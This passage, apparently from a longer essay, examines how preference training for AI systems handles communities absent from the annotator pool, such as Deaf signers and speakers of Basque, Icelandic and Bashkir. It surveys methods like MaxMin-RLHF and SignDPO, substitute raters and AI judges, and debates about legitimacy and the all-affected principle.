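If pooling preferences causes the problem, developers can keep the groups separate. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) began by measuring how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 67% to 72%. They also proved that the mismatch between the pooled scores and a group's own has a minimum size. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks, so it is largest when the group contributes no data.

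Their remedy first sorts annotators into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then tunes the chatbot in rounds, each time raising the score of the worst-off group. This is called a maximin rule because it maximises the minimum score. A group with no annotators gets no reward model, so it has no score and can never be identified as the worst off. If no signers were among the annotators, the final chatbot could be useless to them even if it is fair to every group in the data.

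A very small group fares badly too. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the maximin experiments with smaller and smaller minorities and found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% to come near parity. The likely error in a group's scores falls roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons that group supplied, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

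Mukherjee and colleagues' method uses everyone's choices to learn a set of shared traits, such as liking short answers, and each group's choices to learn how much that group cares about each trait. In a test on film reviews with a 1% minority, the method's average score by the minority's standard was 0.687, compared with 0.590 for maximin and 0.808 for a system given the true preferences. On school mathematics problems, it did better than maximin when the minority's share was 1, 5 or 10%, but worse at 15 and 20%. The groups were artificial, and the researchers calculated their choices from formulas and gave both groups a trait in common in each test. How much signers and non-signers have in common when they judge a translation is an open question.

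The shared method's error guarantee depends on the size of the whole dataset, but it does not extend to a group with no data. The method can estimate the weights a group places on the traits only from that group's own choices. Without those choices, any weights fit equally well, as in the original argument about likelihood.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that predict choices from annotators' characteristics, including demographic ones. Such a model might predict young signers' choices reasonably well from data on young people, but it could not estimate what difference signing makes, because no annotator in its data signs. The review also discusses whether developers should aim for the average benefit, the benefit to one group, a personalised system or something robust across groups, which they would have to decide even if they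 had more data.

Having a few annotators rather than none therefore makes a very large difference in practice. One per cent of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons is still 1,000 that these methods can use.

### SignDPO: preference training with no one to prefer

*SignDPO* (Pu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to improve a program that translates signing into text, but no person judged any of the preference pairs. The program's input is the movement of 69 points on the signer's hands, face and upper body. For American Sign Language, it first learned from *YouTube-ASL* (2023), a collection of 984 hours of captioned video with more than 2,500 signers. Preference training followed, using three smaller datasets of signing with written translations.

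In this stage the dataset's own translation always counts as correct, and a computer makes the "non-preferred" examples. Most of them are damaged recordings:

- a skeleton from a different recording
- a skeleton with every point set to zero
- a recording with scattered frames blanked out
- a recording with one hand removed, usually the right
- frames in reverse order
- frames in random order

The damage affects either the whole recording or a short stretch around the frame that most influences the program's translation. Training rewards the program for giving the correct translation a higher probability with the intact recording than with the damaged one.

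These pairs have one output and two inputs, unlike ordinary preference pairs, so the term that cancels in DPO's derivation may not cancel here. The comparison can still be useful in training, but it no longer represents the probability that a person would choose one option over the other.

The remaining examples are wrong translations. Pu and colleagues ran their program on the benchmark recordings, kept the outputs that differed from the correct translation, and scored them with automatic measures of adequacy, faithfulness and fluency. They then trained a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to turn a correct translation into a flawed one with given scores. These pairs do have the usual form, two translations of one recording.

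SignDPO's results are good compared with those of earlier systems that also do not use glosses. The comparison uses BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words and has a maximum of 100.

| Benchmark | SignDPO | Best earlier gloss-free system listed |
|---|---|---|
| CSL-Daily (Chinese Sign Language) | 28.36 | 26.36 |
| OpenASL (American Sign Language) | 24.35 | 23.14 |
| How2Sign (American Sign Language) | 15.58 | 12.40 |

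Pu and colleagues report that SignDPO gains more than five points on How2Sign, but they compare it with a system that scored 9.70. Their table includes an earlier system that scored 12.40, and the gain over that one is about three points. On CSL-Daily, they measured the effect of each stage. Ordinary training on the correct translations scored 21.81, adding only the wrong translations raised the score to 25.10, and the full method reached 28.36.

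The procedure is flawed because the language model that writes wrong translations learned from outputs on the development and test sets, along with the correct answers. This may have leaked information about the test into training. The effect is probably small on CSL-Daily, where the system still scored 27.95 without the wrong translations, ahead of every earlier gloss-free system. Pu and colleagues do not report the same check for the two American datasets.

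### What "preferred" means here

A defender of SignDPO can fairly say that it aims for accuracy and was never meant to capture anyone's tastes. No one needs to ask a Deaf person whether a recording played backwards is a worse guide to what the signer meant. On this view, DPO is just a convenient way to train a program on contrasts between correct and incorrect examples. A program that tracks the hands and the order of movements more closely should serve signers better, whoever designed it.

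This is a good defence of the method, but it abandons the ordinary meaning of "preference". Pu and colleagues describe aligning the program's output with "human-preferred linguistic patterns", although no human ranked any outputs. In SignDPO, a preferred translation is one that matches the reference. The human judgement in the system therefore comes from whoever wrote the references, and their role differed greatly between the three datasets.

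*How2Sign* (Duarte, Palaskar and colleagues, 2020) started with spoken instructional videos and the English transcripts that the uploaders had supplied. Signers watched each video with subtitles, then signed the content while it played again at three-quarters speed. Of the 11 signers, four were Deaf, two hard of hearing and five hearing. They decided how to sign the English but had no say in its wording, which now serves as the correct translation of their signing.

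OpenASL is closer to translation in the usual sense. In *Open-Domain Sign Language Translation Learned from Online Video*, Shi, Shakhnarovich and colleagues (2022) took its captions from two American Sign Language news channels and from National Association of the Deaf videos. Most of the signing in these videos was not interpreted from speech, and signers or their colleagues probably wrote many of the captions. Professional interpreters corrected the captions in the development and test sets.

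Deaf people had their largest documented role in CSL-Daily, but here too the written sentences came before the signing. According to *Improving Sign Language Translation with Monolingual Data by Sign Back-Translation* (2021), a sign language linguist and several sign language teachers prepared the Chinese sentences, mostly from textbooks and test material. Ten native deaf signers then recorded them in sign, and senior native signers worked with the researchers on the annotation.

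In one How2Sign example, the reference has "we're going to be learning", while a simpler version of the translation program produced "I will show you". Pu and colleagues count this as an error. But the reference wording comes from an English-speaking presenter, and only someone who understood the signing could say which version was closer to it.

The researchers' own taste also affects the SignDPO paper's comparison. In an OpenASL example, the paper faults ordinary training for changing "will be happy" to "are glad" because this loses the future tense. SignDPO's version, "are pleased", also loses it, yet the paper calls that version the most elegant and precise.

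Signers who read English well could settle such cases by watching the recording and choosing between the two translations. Ten native signers recorded CSL-Daily in a studio. If each had compared 100 pairs of translations, they would have produced 1,000 preference pairs from people who understood the signing.

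## Substitutes for the missing annotators, and how far they go wrong

A project with no annotators from the community still needs a way to decide which outputs are better. SignDPO relied on existing reference translations. Other projects use hearing people who sign, crowd workers from outside the community, machine-translated English preference data, or another AI model. Developers use each of these as a stand-in for the community's own judgements.

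To test a stand-in, researchers give it items that community members have also judged and compare the answers. Average scores show whether the stand-in is more lenient overall. A rank correlation measures how closely the two sides agree on the order of the items, and is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. A stand-in can match the community's average score and still rank the items differently. The order matters more for preference training because a reward model learns from choices between outputs.

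### Hearing people who sign

Interpreters know both languages, so they can spot a translation that has dropped a "not" and check signing against the speech it came from. But an interpreter who has heard the speech already knows what the signing is supposed to mean, and may overestimate how clear it is to someone who hasn't. Fewer than 10% of deaf signers could fully understand the interpreters on Chinese television, who presumably thought their signing was clear.

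In *Attitudes Toward Signing Avatars Vary Depending on Hearing Status*, Quandt, Willis and colleagues (2022) compared how 83 deaf, 34 hard-of-hearing and 67 hearing ASL users rated a human signer and two avatars producing the same eight signs, such as MILK and LIBRARY. One avatar reproduced a real signer's recorded movements, and the other followed movements that a signer had written out in code. Participants rated each signer and avatar from 1 to 5 on clarity, naturalness, trust and general impression.

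All three groups preferred the human, then the avatar with recorded movements, then the coded one. For ease of understanding, the average scores were 4.62, 3.79 and 2.62. Deaf participants were somewhat harsher, with an average attitude score (comfort and trust combined) of 3.17, compared with 3.44 for hearing participants and 3.65 for hard-of-hearing ones. These differences were small compared with those between the signers.

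Ratings also varied with when people had learned to sign. Later learners gave the coded avatar higher marks on all four measures, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.39, and gave the human signer slightly lower marks for clarity and general impression, so they saw a smaller gap between the best signing and the worst. A reward model trained on their choices would probably still score the human signer higher, but it would penalise stiff animation less and might not distinguish between two avatars of similar quality.

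It is unclear how much of this comes from being hearing. Deaf participants had started signing at about six on average and hearing participants at 17, so some of it may come from learning to sign later. A hearing person with deaf parents might judge much as a deaf person does. The test items were also mostly single signs, which contain little grammar. Raters who agree about which avatar signs MILK better may still disagree about the use of space in a long explanation.

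### Raters from outside the community

Crowd workers who don't know a sign language can judge only the written half of a translation. Outsiders who do understand the language may still miss offence that community members would notice.

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 comments in English, 175 of them ableist (demeaning to disabled people). They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models to rate how ableist each comment was on a scale of 1 to 10.

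| Rater | Average for ableist comments | Average for other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Non-disabled people scored the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did, but scored the others almost the same. No fixed correction would repair this, because adding a point to all their scores would make the scores for harmless comments too high, and adding it only to the ableist comments would require already knowing which ones those are.

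The result may not carry over to Deaf signers, because only 26 of the study's 170 disabled participants were deaf or hard of hearing. The 170 include 40 people from a later stage of the study.

Outsiders can also see offence in language that insiders find harmless. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research showing that tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labelled "offensive", and note that people who do not speak the variety often perceive it as obscene. The same crowd worker might miss insults aimed at a minority and also mistake that minority's ordinary speech for insults.

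The public can seldom find out who the crowd workers were. Xu and colleagues report that the makers of major models almost stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. They also cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. A developer who discards a lone dissenting answer as an error may therefore lose the view of the only annotator from the community concerned.

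### English preferences in translation

Large preference datasets are rare outside English, according to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a public website the French government set up to collect preferences in French. Developers working on smaller languages sometimes translate an English dataset instead.

*Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes a team that found no preference data in Basque, a language of northern Spain and south-western France. The team instead machine-translated UltraFeedback, a set of almost 64,000 English examples. It described the resulting models as aligned to human preferences, but the preferences came from GPT-4's ratings of the original English text.

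This method assumes that the better of two English texts is still the better one after translation. *MuRating* (2025), which used the method to train a program that rates the quality of multilingual text, states the assumption as a formula. In words:

P(A chosen over B in the new language) ≈ P(A chosen over B in English)

The assumption is reasonable for content. If reply A gives the right dose of a medicine and reply B the wrong one, a competent translation keeps the difference. But suppose a Basque reader's score for a reply is the sum of a content score, c, and a language score, l. The reader's choice then depends on

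(c(A) − c(B)) + (l(A) − l(B))

Whoever judged the English replies could not consider the quality of the Basque, because the translations did not exist yet. The same program translated both replies, so the translations probably contain similar mistakes and often differ little in quality. The reward model is therefore trained on few examples of good Basque next to bad Basque.

Translated judgements can still be useful. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, 2026) translated 100,000 English examples, each with a score and an explanation, into Spanish and Basque and used them to train AI judges. On a translated test of 500 items, small models trained on all three languages reached an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct scores in Basque, up from 0.57 without the training. Professional translators then corrected the test items, but the corrections did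 not substantially change how the models compared.

However, no Basque speaker had set the correct scores. GPT-4o had written each English answer to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and the translated answer kept that score. The team's second test used human ratings, but they were ratings of the English originals. The high correlation is good evidence that judgements of content still hold after translation, but it does not show that Basque speakers would agree with the scores, least of all about the quality of the Basque.

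The same limit applies to m-RewardBench, a benchmark of English preference pairs translated into 23 languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models beat the benchmark's earlier baselines. This is real progress at recognising the better content in many languages, but it is measured against English labels.

Rewriting a text in a dialect can also preserve its meaning but lose its style. Linguistics students who speak African American Language had earlier checked one of the tools that Mire and colleagues used to put English prompts and replies into it. They gave the tool's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American Language. Some speakers may want that and others may not, and labels carried over from mainstream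 English cannot show which speakers do.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score outputs or pick the better of two. It is fast and cheap, and it often works in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reports that GPT-4's agreement with people was above 80% in early tests.

That survey searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers up to November 2025 and found 33 that used AI judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little data. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with agreed answers in at least one language. Eight reported no check, and three of those used the judge on text in languages with little data, such as Nepali and Yorùbá. One team built a judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or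 Pacific Island language.

Researchers who did check AI judges in smaller languages got weaker results. In one study, AI judges agreed with people less in Bengali and Odia, and also on answers that involved cultural nuance. Another study found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in languages with less data or a non-Latin script.

A more recent test concerns Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared AI judges' scores for several models with those of native speakers. The rank correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for language correctness, the last too low to rule out chance. The AI judges' average scores for the models ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, while native speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. Like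 the late learners of ASL, the AI judges distinguished less sharply between good and bad. On language correctness, they ranked a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above a much newer Russian model, while native speakers ranked the Russian model higher.

Using several AI judges does not necessarily help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a 2026 study of 42 judges and eight languages, argues that AI judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Judges trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

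AI judges can match insiders' ratings more closely than human outsiders do. In the ableism study, average ratings from GPT-4 and Llama were closer to disabled people's than those from non-disabled people were. But the models were less reliable on individual comments. For toxicity ratings of ableist comments, the rank correlations between the four models and disabled people ranged from 0.36 to 0.51. Disabled people gave 9.67 to a comment telling someone that autism is a gift that "makes you smart", while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Disabled people gave an ableism score of 1.33 to a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism, while Claude and Llama gave it 6 or more.

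Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, because each comment had only about half a dozen human ratings. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested newer but fairly small models as judges on three English datasets. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, matched 90% of the labels in Nectar, 71% in UltraFeedback and 47% in HH-RLHF, the last slightly worse than tossing a coin. AI models supplied the labels for Nectar and UltraFeedback, while people supplied those for HH-RLHF, so the judge may have done well on the first two partly because it was predicting another model's labels. HH-RLHF is also noisy, with human annotators agreeing with each other only about 63% of the time.

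Galatolo and Beloucif then examined the models' internal activity using PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. Before instruction and preference training, this activity differed on average between chosen and rejected replies. After the training, the difference was much smaller or had disappeared. With standard English preference data, the same training made the difference larger. They suggest that a model tuned to one set of preferences loses the ability to tell what other people prefer, which would make it a poor judge for the groups its training left out. Their clearest example is a model with only a billion parameters, so the largest models may not behave the same way.

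Developers can only find out whether an AI judge works in a given language by comparing its judgments with those of speakers. This need not take many people. If speakers judge 400 pairs and the AI judge agrees with them on 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The developer could then let the AI judge handle the rest, at least for the kinds of text that the speakers checked.

### The shortage of qualified evaluators

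Even 400 judgements can be hard to obtain. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that developers can now produce models for small languages much faster than people can check them. Older tools often did a narrow task that was simple to score. Judging a chatbot's answer for fluency, accuracy, safety and cultural fit requires deep knowledge of the language and culture as well as literacy.

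Projects therefore keep returning to a small group of linguists, multilingual academics and volunteers, often without pay. Volunteers tire of long campaigns and drop out. Online recruitment tends to reach emigrants and people with good internet connections, who may judge differently from speakers at home. Communities that have seen outsiders take their data and leave may want time, payment and some control before they help again.

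Marivate, who works on African languages in Pretoria, counts 2,144 of them. At least 150 have some speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark and 20 have a regional language model. These figures cover tools, and nobody in the review has measured how many qualified evaluators there are. Marivate acknowledges that the evidence is strongest for Africa. Some African languages have millions of speakers, so the shortage of evaluators there probably has more to do with money, training and trust than with a lack of people.

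Fewer people can judge sign language translation. A judge has to understand the signing and read the written language well, and schools gave many deaf people little chance to learn both.

Developers can make better use of a few annotators by having them focus on the test items that best separate good systems from bad ones. Marivate describes a statistical method, item response theory, for finding these items. The method needs an initial set of human judgements, which the smallest languages may lack.

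Galatolo and Beloucif propose having members of a group label up to 500 preference pairs. A simple classifier, called a probe, is trained on these labels to tell chosen from rejected replies from a language model's internal activity. The probe then labels as many as 50,000 further pairs, which developers use for ordinary preference training. This worked better than training directly on the same 500 human labels.

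On HH-RLHF, the probe matched 57 to 62% of the human labels, close to the rate at which people agree with each other. Probes also did reasonably well on preferences in seven other languages, but all were widely spoken ones, such as German and Japanese. The full training tests used mainstream English datasets, and another AI model judged the results. The method is promising for small communities, but it needs some labels from the group to start, and nobody in these experiments asked a small community whether it preferred the resulting model.

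### When speakers did the judging

Icelandic has about 350,000 speakers and unusually active government support. In May 2022, Iceland's president led a delegation to American technology companies, which resulted in a partnership with OpenAI. By March 2023, 40 volunteers recruited by a local company, Miðeind, had spent several weeks helping to train GPT-4, according to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023).

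In the task described in OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, the volunteers gave GPT-4 a prompt, picked the best of four replies and edited it into an ideal one. Choosing a reply recorded a preference. Editing it also let them supply good Icelandic that none of the four contained, which an ordinary preference pair doesn't allow. OpenAI says the process gives results with 100 examples, whereas an earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had failed to produce correct Icelandic.

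One round did not fix the language. OpenAI shows a reply about the Icelandic custom of letting babies nap outdoors in prams. The content was right, but a speaker still had to correct the grammar and spelling.

Besides preferences, Iceland then gave OpenAI tests for measuring progress and, by September 2024, access to over four billion words of text, according to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *The Icelandic Approach* (2024). The ministry reports that the GPT models improved gradually with each update. Nobody tested the model with and without the volunteers' judgements, so the improvement may have come more from the text, or from better models generally. Critics were still pointing to failures in Icelandic in 2026.

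The ministry was also preparing a campaign in which the public would help decide what counts as toxic or biased in Icelandic. The ministry believes technology companies should not make these decisions alone. Defining toxicity would involve the public in setting the company's goal, not just in helping to reach it as volunteers do when they correct grammar.

In a larger study, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) invited anyone who spoke Basque to compare replies from pairs of models over 14 days. About 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. They judged content separately from language, whereas translated data mixes the two up. If the two judgements conflicted, they answered a third question about overall quality.

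Most participants had a degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level, so they were not representative of Basque speakers. Prizes for activity attracted some people who clicked through comparisons to win, and the team had to find and ban them.

Speakers ranked the models differently from the standard tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 85% on those tests and GPT-4o 81%, but speakers preferred GPT-4o overall. They rated the team's own largest model about level with both for its Basque, but behind GPT-4o for content. The standard tests also understated the value of training on examples of instructions and replies, which raised the scores from speakers by nearly 100 points, a clear gain on that scale, but barely changed the test results.

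Yet average scores on Basque tests ranked the models much as speakers did, with a correlation above 0.8. The correlation was particularly strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Average scores on the English tests had no statistically significant correlation with speakers' rankings. Automatic tests can therefore be a good substitute for Basque speakers, at least for ranking similar models.

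The Basque judgements changed how Sainz and colleagues ranked their models and training methods. The team released them as the first Basque preference dataset but left using them to tune a model for later. *IndoPref* (2025) provides a similar dataset for Indonesian. Native speakers wrote many of the prompts and then rated replies for relevance and fluency.

### What a stand-in can judge

Judging meaning is the safest task to give to substitutes. A hearing interpreter can tell whether a translation is faithful, and a label such as "this answer is wrong" usually still applies after the answer is translated. An AI judge can also help once speakers have checked how well it works in their language.

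Substitutes can do part of the work of judging grammar. Fluent outsiders can catch many errors, and the AI judges of Bashkir had some success. But the AI judges did much worse at recognising correct Bashkir overall, which native speakers could do. Translated English preferences contain no information about the new language's grammar.

The right tone depends on the reader. *We do use it, but not how hearing people think* (Huffman, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and interviewed 11 about tools such as ChatGPT. One Deaf participant used such a tool to reword messages to hearing relatives, asking for a tone that was "casual but sound firm", and reported less conflict. Several others used one to soften a directness that is normal among Deaf people but can seem blunt to hearing people. A hearing rater may be the better judge of how a hearing relative will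 take such a message, but only the writer can say whether it still expresses what they meant. For a message between two Deaf people, the hearing rater's sense of politeness may be wrong.

Judging offence is riskier to delegate, because outsiders and AI models both miss offensive comments and flag harmless ones. They can catch open abuse, but the comments that disabled people rated much more harshly than the models did often looked like compliments. A rule that flags more comments would also flag people explaining why a word hurts them.

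Usefulness is the hardest thing for a stand-in to judge because it depends on the user's own life. In the same survey, people whose main language was ASL rated their comfort in writing English at 3.6 out of 5 without AI tools and 4.0 with them, while the ratings of those whose main language was English fell from 4.6 to 4.5. The groups were small (44 and 18 people), and the overall change was not statistically significant. Some fluent writers of English found the AI's wording fake or unnatural, while one ASL user preferred it to a human tutor because it was less embarrassing. A deaf evaluator who writes English easily could therefore misjudge how useful the tool is to another deaf person.

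## What annotators' judgements are for, and what their absence damages

How much a stand-in's mistakes matter depends on why the developers wanted the judgements. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgement to more cases, supply evidence about something the designers don't know, or exercise some authority over how the system behaves. Leaving a community out causes a different kind of problem in each case.

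### Extending the designers' judgement

Designers cannot look at every output, so they may hire annotators to judge as the designers would. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. When choosing annotators, they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

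If a team built a sign language translator this way, its annotators would be there to reproduce the team's views. People who don't sign may do that very well, so the lack of signers would not be a fault in the annotation. A signer might do it worse. Each time she rejected a smooth translation because it had dropped a "not", she would be disagreeing with designers who cannot see the error, and after enough disagreements she would lose the job. Coyne concludes that worries about annotator diversity are misplaced on this model.

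The complaint is then that the designers decide what counts as good signing. Coyne gives two reasons for leaving some decisions with them. A company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks, and if it makes the decisions itself, everyone knows who is responsible for any harm. These are good reasons for letting a company decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. They are weaker for a signing avatar, because the company does not own the language. Whether the avatar uses the space around it or follows English word order is a matter of grammar, though an engineer may mistake it for style.

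### Supplying evidence

Annotators may instead know something that the designers do not. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks.

Whether a translation has kept the patient's "not" is a fact. The annotators need to understand the signing, and it does not matter much who they are. Adding more people helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong, a condition of the jury theorem named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. In the invented medicine example, only 20% of non-signers preferred the faithful translation, compared with 90% of signers. If annotators judge independently and the majority decides, the chance of choosing the faithful translation is:

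| Annotators | Chance that the majority chooses the faithful translation |
|---|---|
| 5 non-signers | about 6% |
| 25 non-signers | about 0.04% |
| 5 signers | about 99% |

Hiring more non-signers makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Whether a phrase is offensive depends more on what a community thinks, so the obvious method is to ask a representative sample of that community. Coyne recommends a wide range of annotators for finding out how a system might harm people, because people in a particular position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A very small group may need several annotators for this purpose, even if a representative sample of the population would include none of its members.

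When a community is missing from this kind of work, the sample is biased and the conclusions may be false. Researchers can measure the error by comparing a stand-in's judgements with those of community members, as they did for ableist comments and Bashkir. They can also reduce it with better evidence from any source, including a better stand-in.

### Having authority to decide

In Coyne's third model, designers must follow the annotators' choices because of who the annotators are. The annotators act as a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne recommends this for political controversies, where reasonable people keep disagreeing and have no independent standard to appeal to.

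One annotator hired from a website has no such authority. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the company has agreed to accept their decisions. A company that has agreed to this cannot then dismiss annotators for disagreeing with it.

If a community is missing here, the decision lacks legitimacy because people who should have shared in making it did not, even though the result might be exactly what they wanted.

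Coyne also warns against advertising one model while using another. A company might keep only the raters who agreed with its engineers, then announce that Deaf people had approved its avatar. If the avatar then caused harm, the raters would appear to share the blame, although the company had kept control throughout. Coyne compares this to laundering responsibility.

One project may need all three models. For a hospital's translation avatar, signers could supply evidence about its accuracy, the company could choose the colour of its shirt, and Deaf patients could share in deciding whether the hospital may use it instead of an interpreter. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions, but acknowledges that someone must still decide how much weight each gets when they conflict.

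### A program that predicts perfectly

If a program could always predict correctly which of two outputs any Deaf signer would choose, a company could use it to tune a translator without ever asking a signer anything.

Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise" imagines something similar. Its supercomputer, Multivac, interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country (Revel and Pénigaud, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, 2025). Real predictors are far less reliable. In a Brazilian experiment, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that language models were more accurate at predicting the political preferences of people who were younger, more liberal or more educated. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) warns that filling in missing votes by prediction can strengthen, weaken or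 reorder the support that proposals appear to have. Assuming that prediction is perfect sets these errors aside, so the only question left is whether anything else is wrong with it.

If annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, the program is irrelevant, because signers' preferences were never the target. If they are there to supply evidence about what signers prefer, the program solves the problem completely. If they have authority, it solves nothing, because no signer has decided anything. The argument that something is still missing runs as follows:

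1. The program tells the company what signers would choose.
2. Knowing what people would choose is different from their choosing it.
3. Signers have a right to make, or share in, some decisions about systems that use their language.
4. Taking a decision that belongs to other people wrongs them, even if they would have decided the same way.
5. A company that makes those decisions using the program alone therefore wrongs signers, however accurate it is.

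Medical ethics supports the second premise. Researchers have proposed AI systems that predict what treatment an unconscious patient would want, because relatives, who usually have to guess, are wrong about a third of the time. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, rank even a highly accurate prediction below a wish that the patient wrote down in advance. One reason is that the written wish is better evidence. They also argue, quoting the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that a written directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". The patient makes a decision by writing it, much as someone makes a commitment by signing a contract. This second reason would apply even if the prediction were perfect.

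The fourth premise is familiar from voting. Even if a man knows exactly how his wife will vote, he isn't allowed to fill in her ballot.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes further losses when AI systems represent people by predicting their views, even if the systems work well. People no longer take part in public life, and many philosophers consider taking part good in itself. They also lose the chance to change their minds by meeting people who disagree. Suppose signers from two regions disagree about which signs an avatar should use. In a meeting, each side might come to see why the other cares. An AI system could predict the compromise they would reach without the two sides meeting, but whichever side lost out would have less reason to accept it.

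### The reply that results are what matter

A defender of the program can reject the third premise by arguing that people want a say because others usually get their interests wrong. If a program never gets them wrong, a say has no further purpose, and insisting on one takes time that signers could spend on something else. A deaf patient in an emergency department needs a translation that keeps the word "not", whether or not a committee of signers approved the software.

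Fair procedures can also produce bad results. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that democratic agreement does not make a norm correct, and that majorities have often supported discrimination. A system that serves signers well could be better for them than a badly designed one from a properly elected body.

The researchers who want to predict patients' wishes do not go quite this far. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes "getting the right answer" as one way to respect a patient's autonomy. But Funer and Hempeler report that several of its supporters, replying to critics, agreed that autonomy involves more than satisfied preferences. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) mainly defend the method as an improvement on relatives'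 guesses. An early prototype's predictions were correct up to about 71% of the time, as good as those of typical relatives or better. Earp and colleagues also recommend getting people's permission to use their data while they can still give it.

The case for using a program to predict a patient's wishes depends on the patient being unable to answer. Deaf signers can answer, so a company that predicts their wishes has chosen not to ask. To check whether the program was accurate, it would still need to ask them, and it would need to keep asking as their preferences changed.

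How much the missing decision matters depends on what is being decided. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when someone sets a chatbot's conversational manners. The reply about results is convincing for the speed of an avatar's signing, particularly if users can change it. It is much less convincing when a hospital decides whether to stop booking interpreters, because patients cannot easily go elsewhere and a mistake may be hard to undo. They need some power to object, which a correct prediction does not give them.

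### Should everyone affected have a say?

The third premise needs a reason why signers have a right to share in these decisions. One candidate is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave it a well-known modern form, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available.

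The principle doesn't necessarily require a vote, since people can also influence a decision by speaking at a meeting, joining a union or relying on a law that makes officials consider their interests. Several philosophers apply the principle to companies and charities as well as governments, as it would have to be for it to cover AI developers.

Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich use it in a case close to the perfect predictor. They discuss the roughly $100 million that the Gates Foundation gave to fight AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell, but infant and maternal mortality rose, and some critics argue that the higher pay in AIDS work had drawn staff away from ordinary care. People in Botswana had little opportunity to influence the programme. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation would have owed them influence even if it had done only good. They think it is disrespectful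 to decide for other adults what their interests are and how to advance them, and that philanthropy should be "done with rather than done to" the people it benefits. Many sign language projects are also presented as help for deaf people, so the same criticism could apply to them.

Dahl himself saw difficulties with the all-affected principle. Because American policy affects Latin America, the principle might give Latin Americans a vote in American elections. People affected more might also deserve more votes, which is hard to reconcile with one person, one vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that the principle excludes people as well as including them, and that rights based on interests may not be equal.

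Other critics think that being affected is the wrong basis for having a say. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, argues that what is decided often matters more than who decides. If a deaf patient has a right to understand her doctor, a hospital must respect it however people vote. Laura Valentini, an Italian who could not vote in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, thinks she was owed a say because she contributed to the country's shared institutions, and that being affected was not enough.

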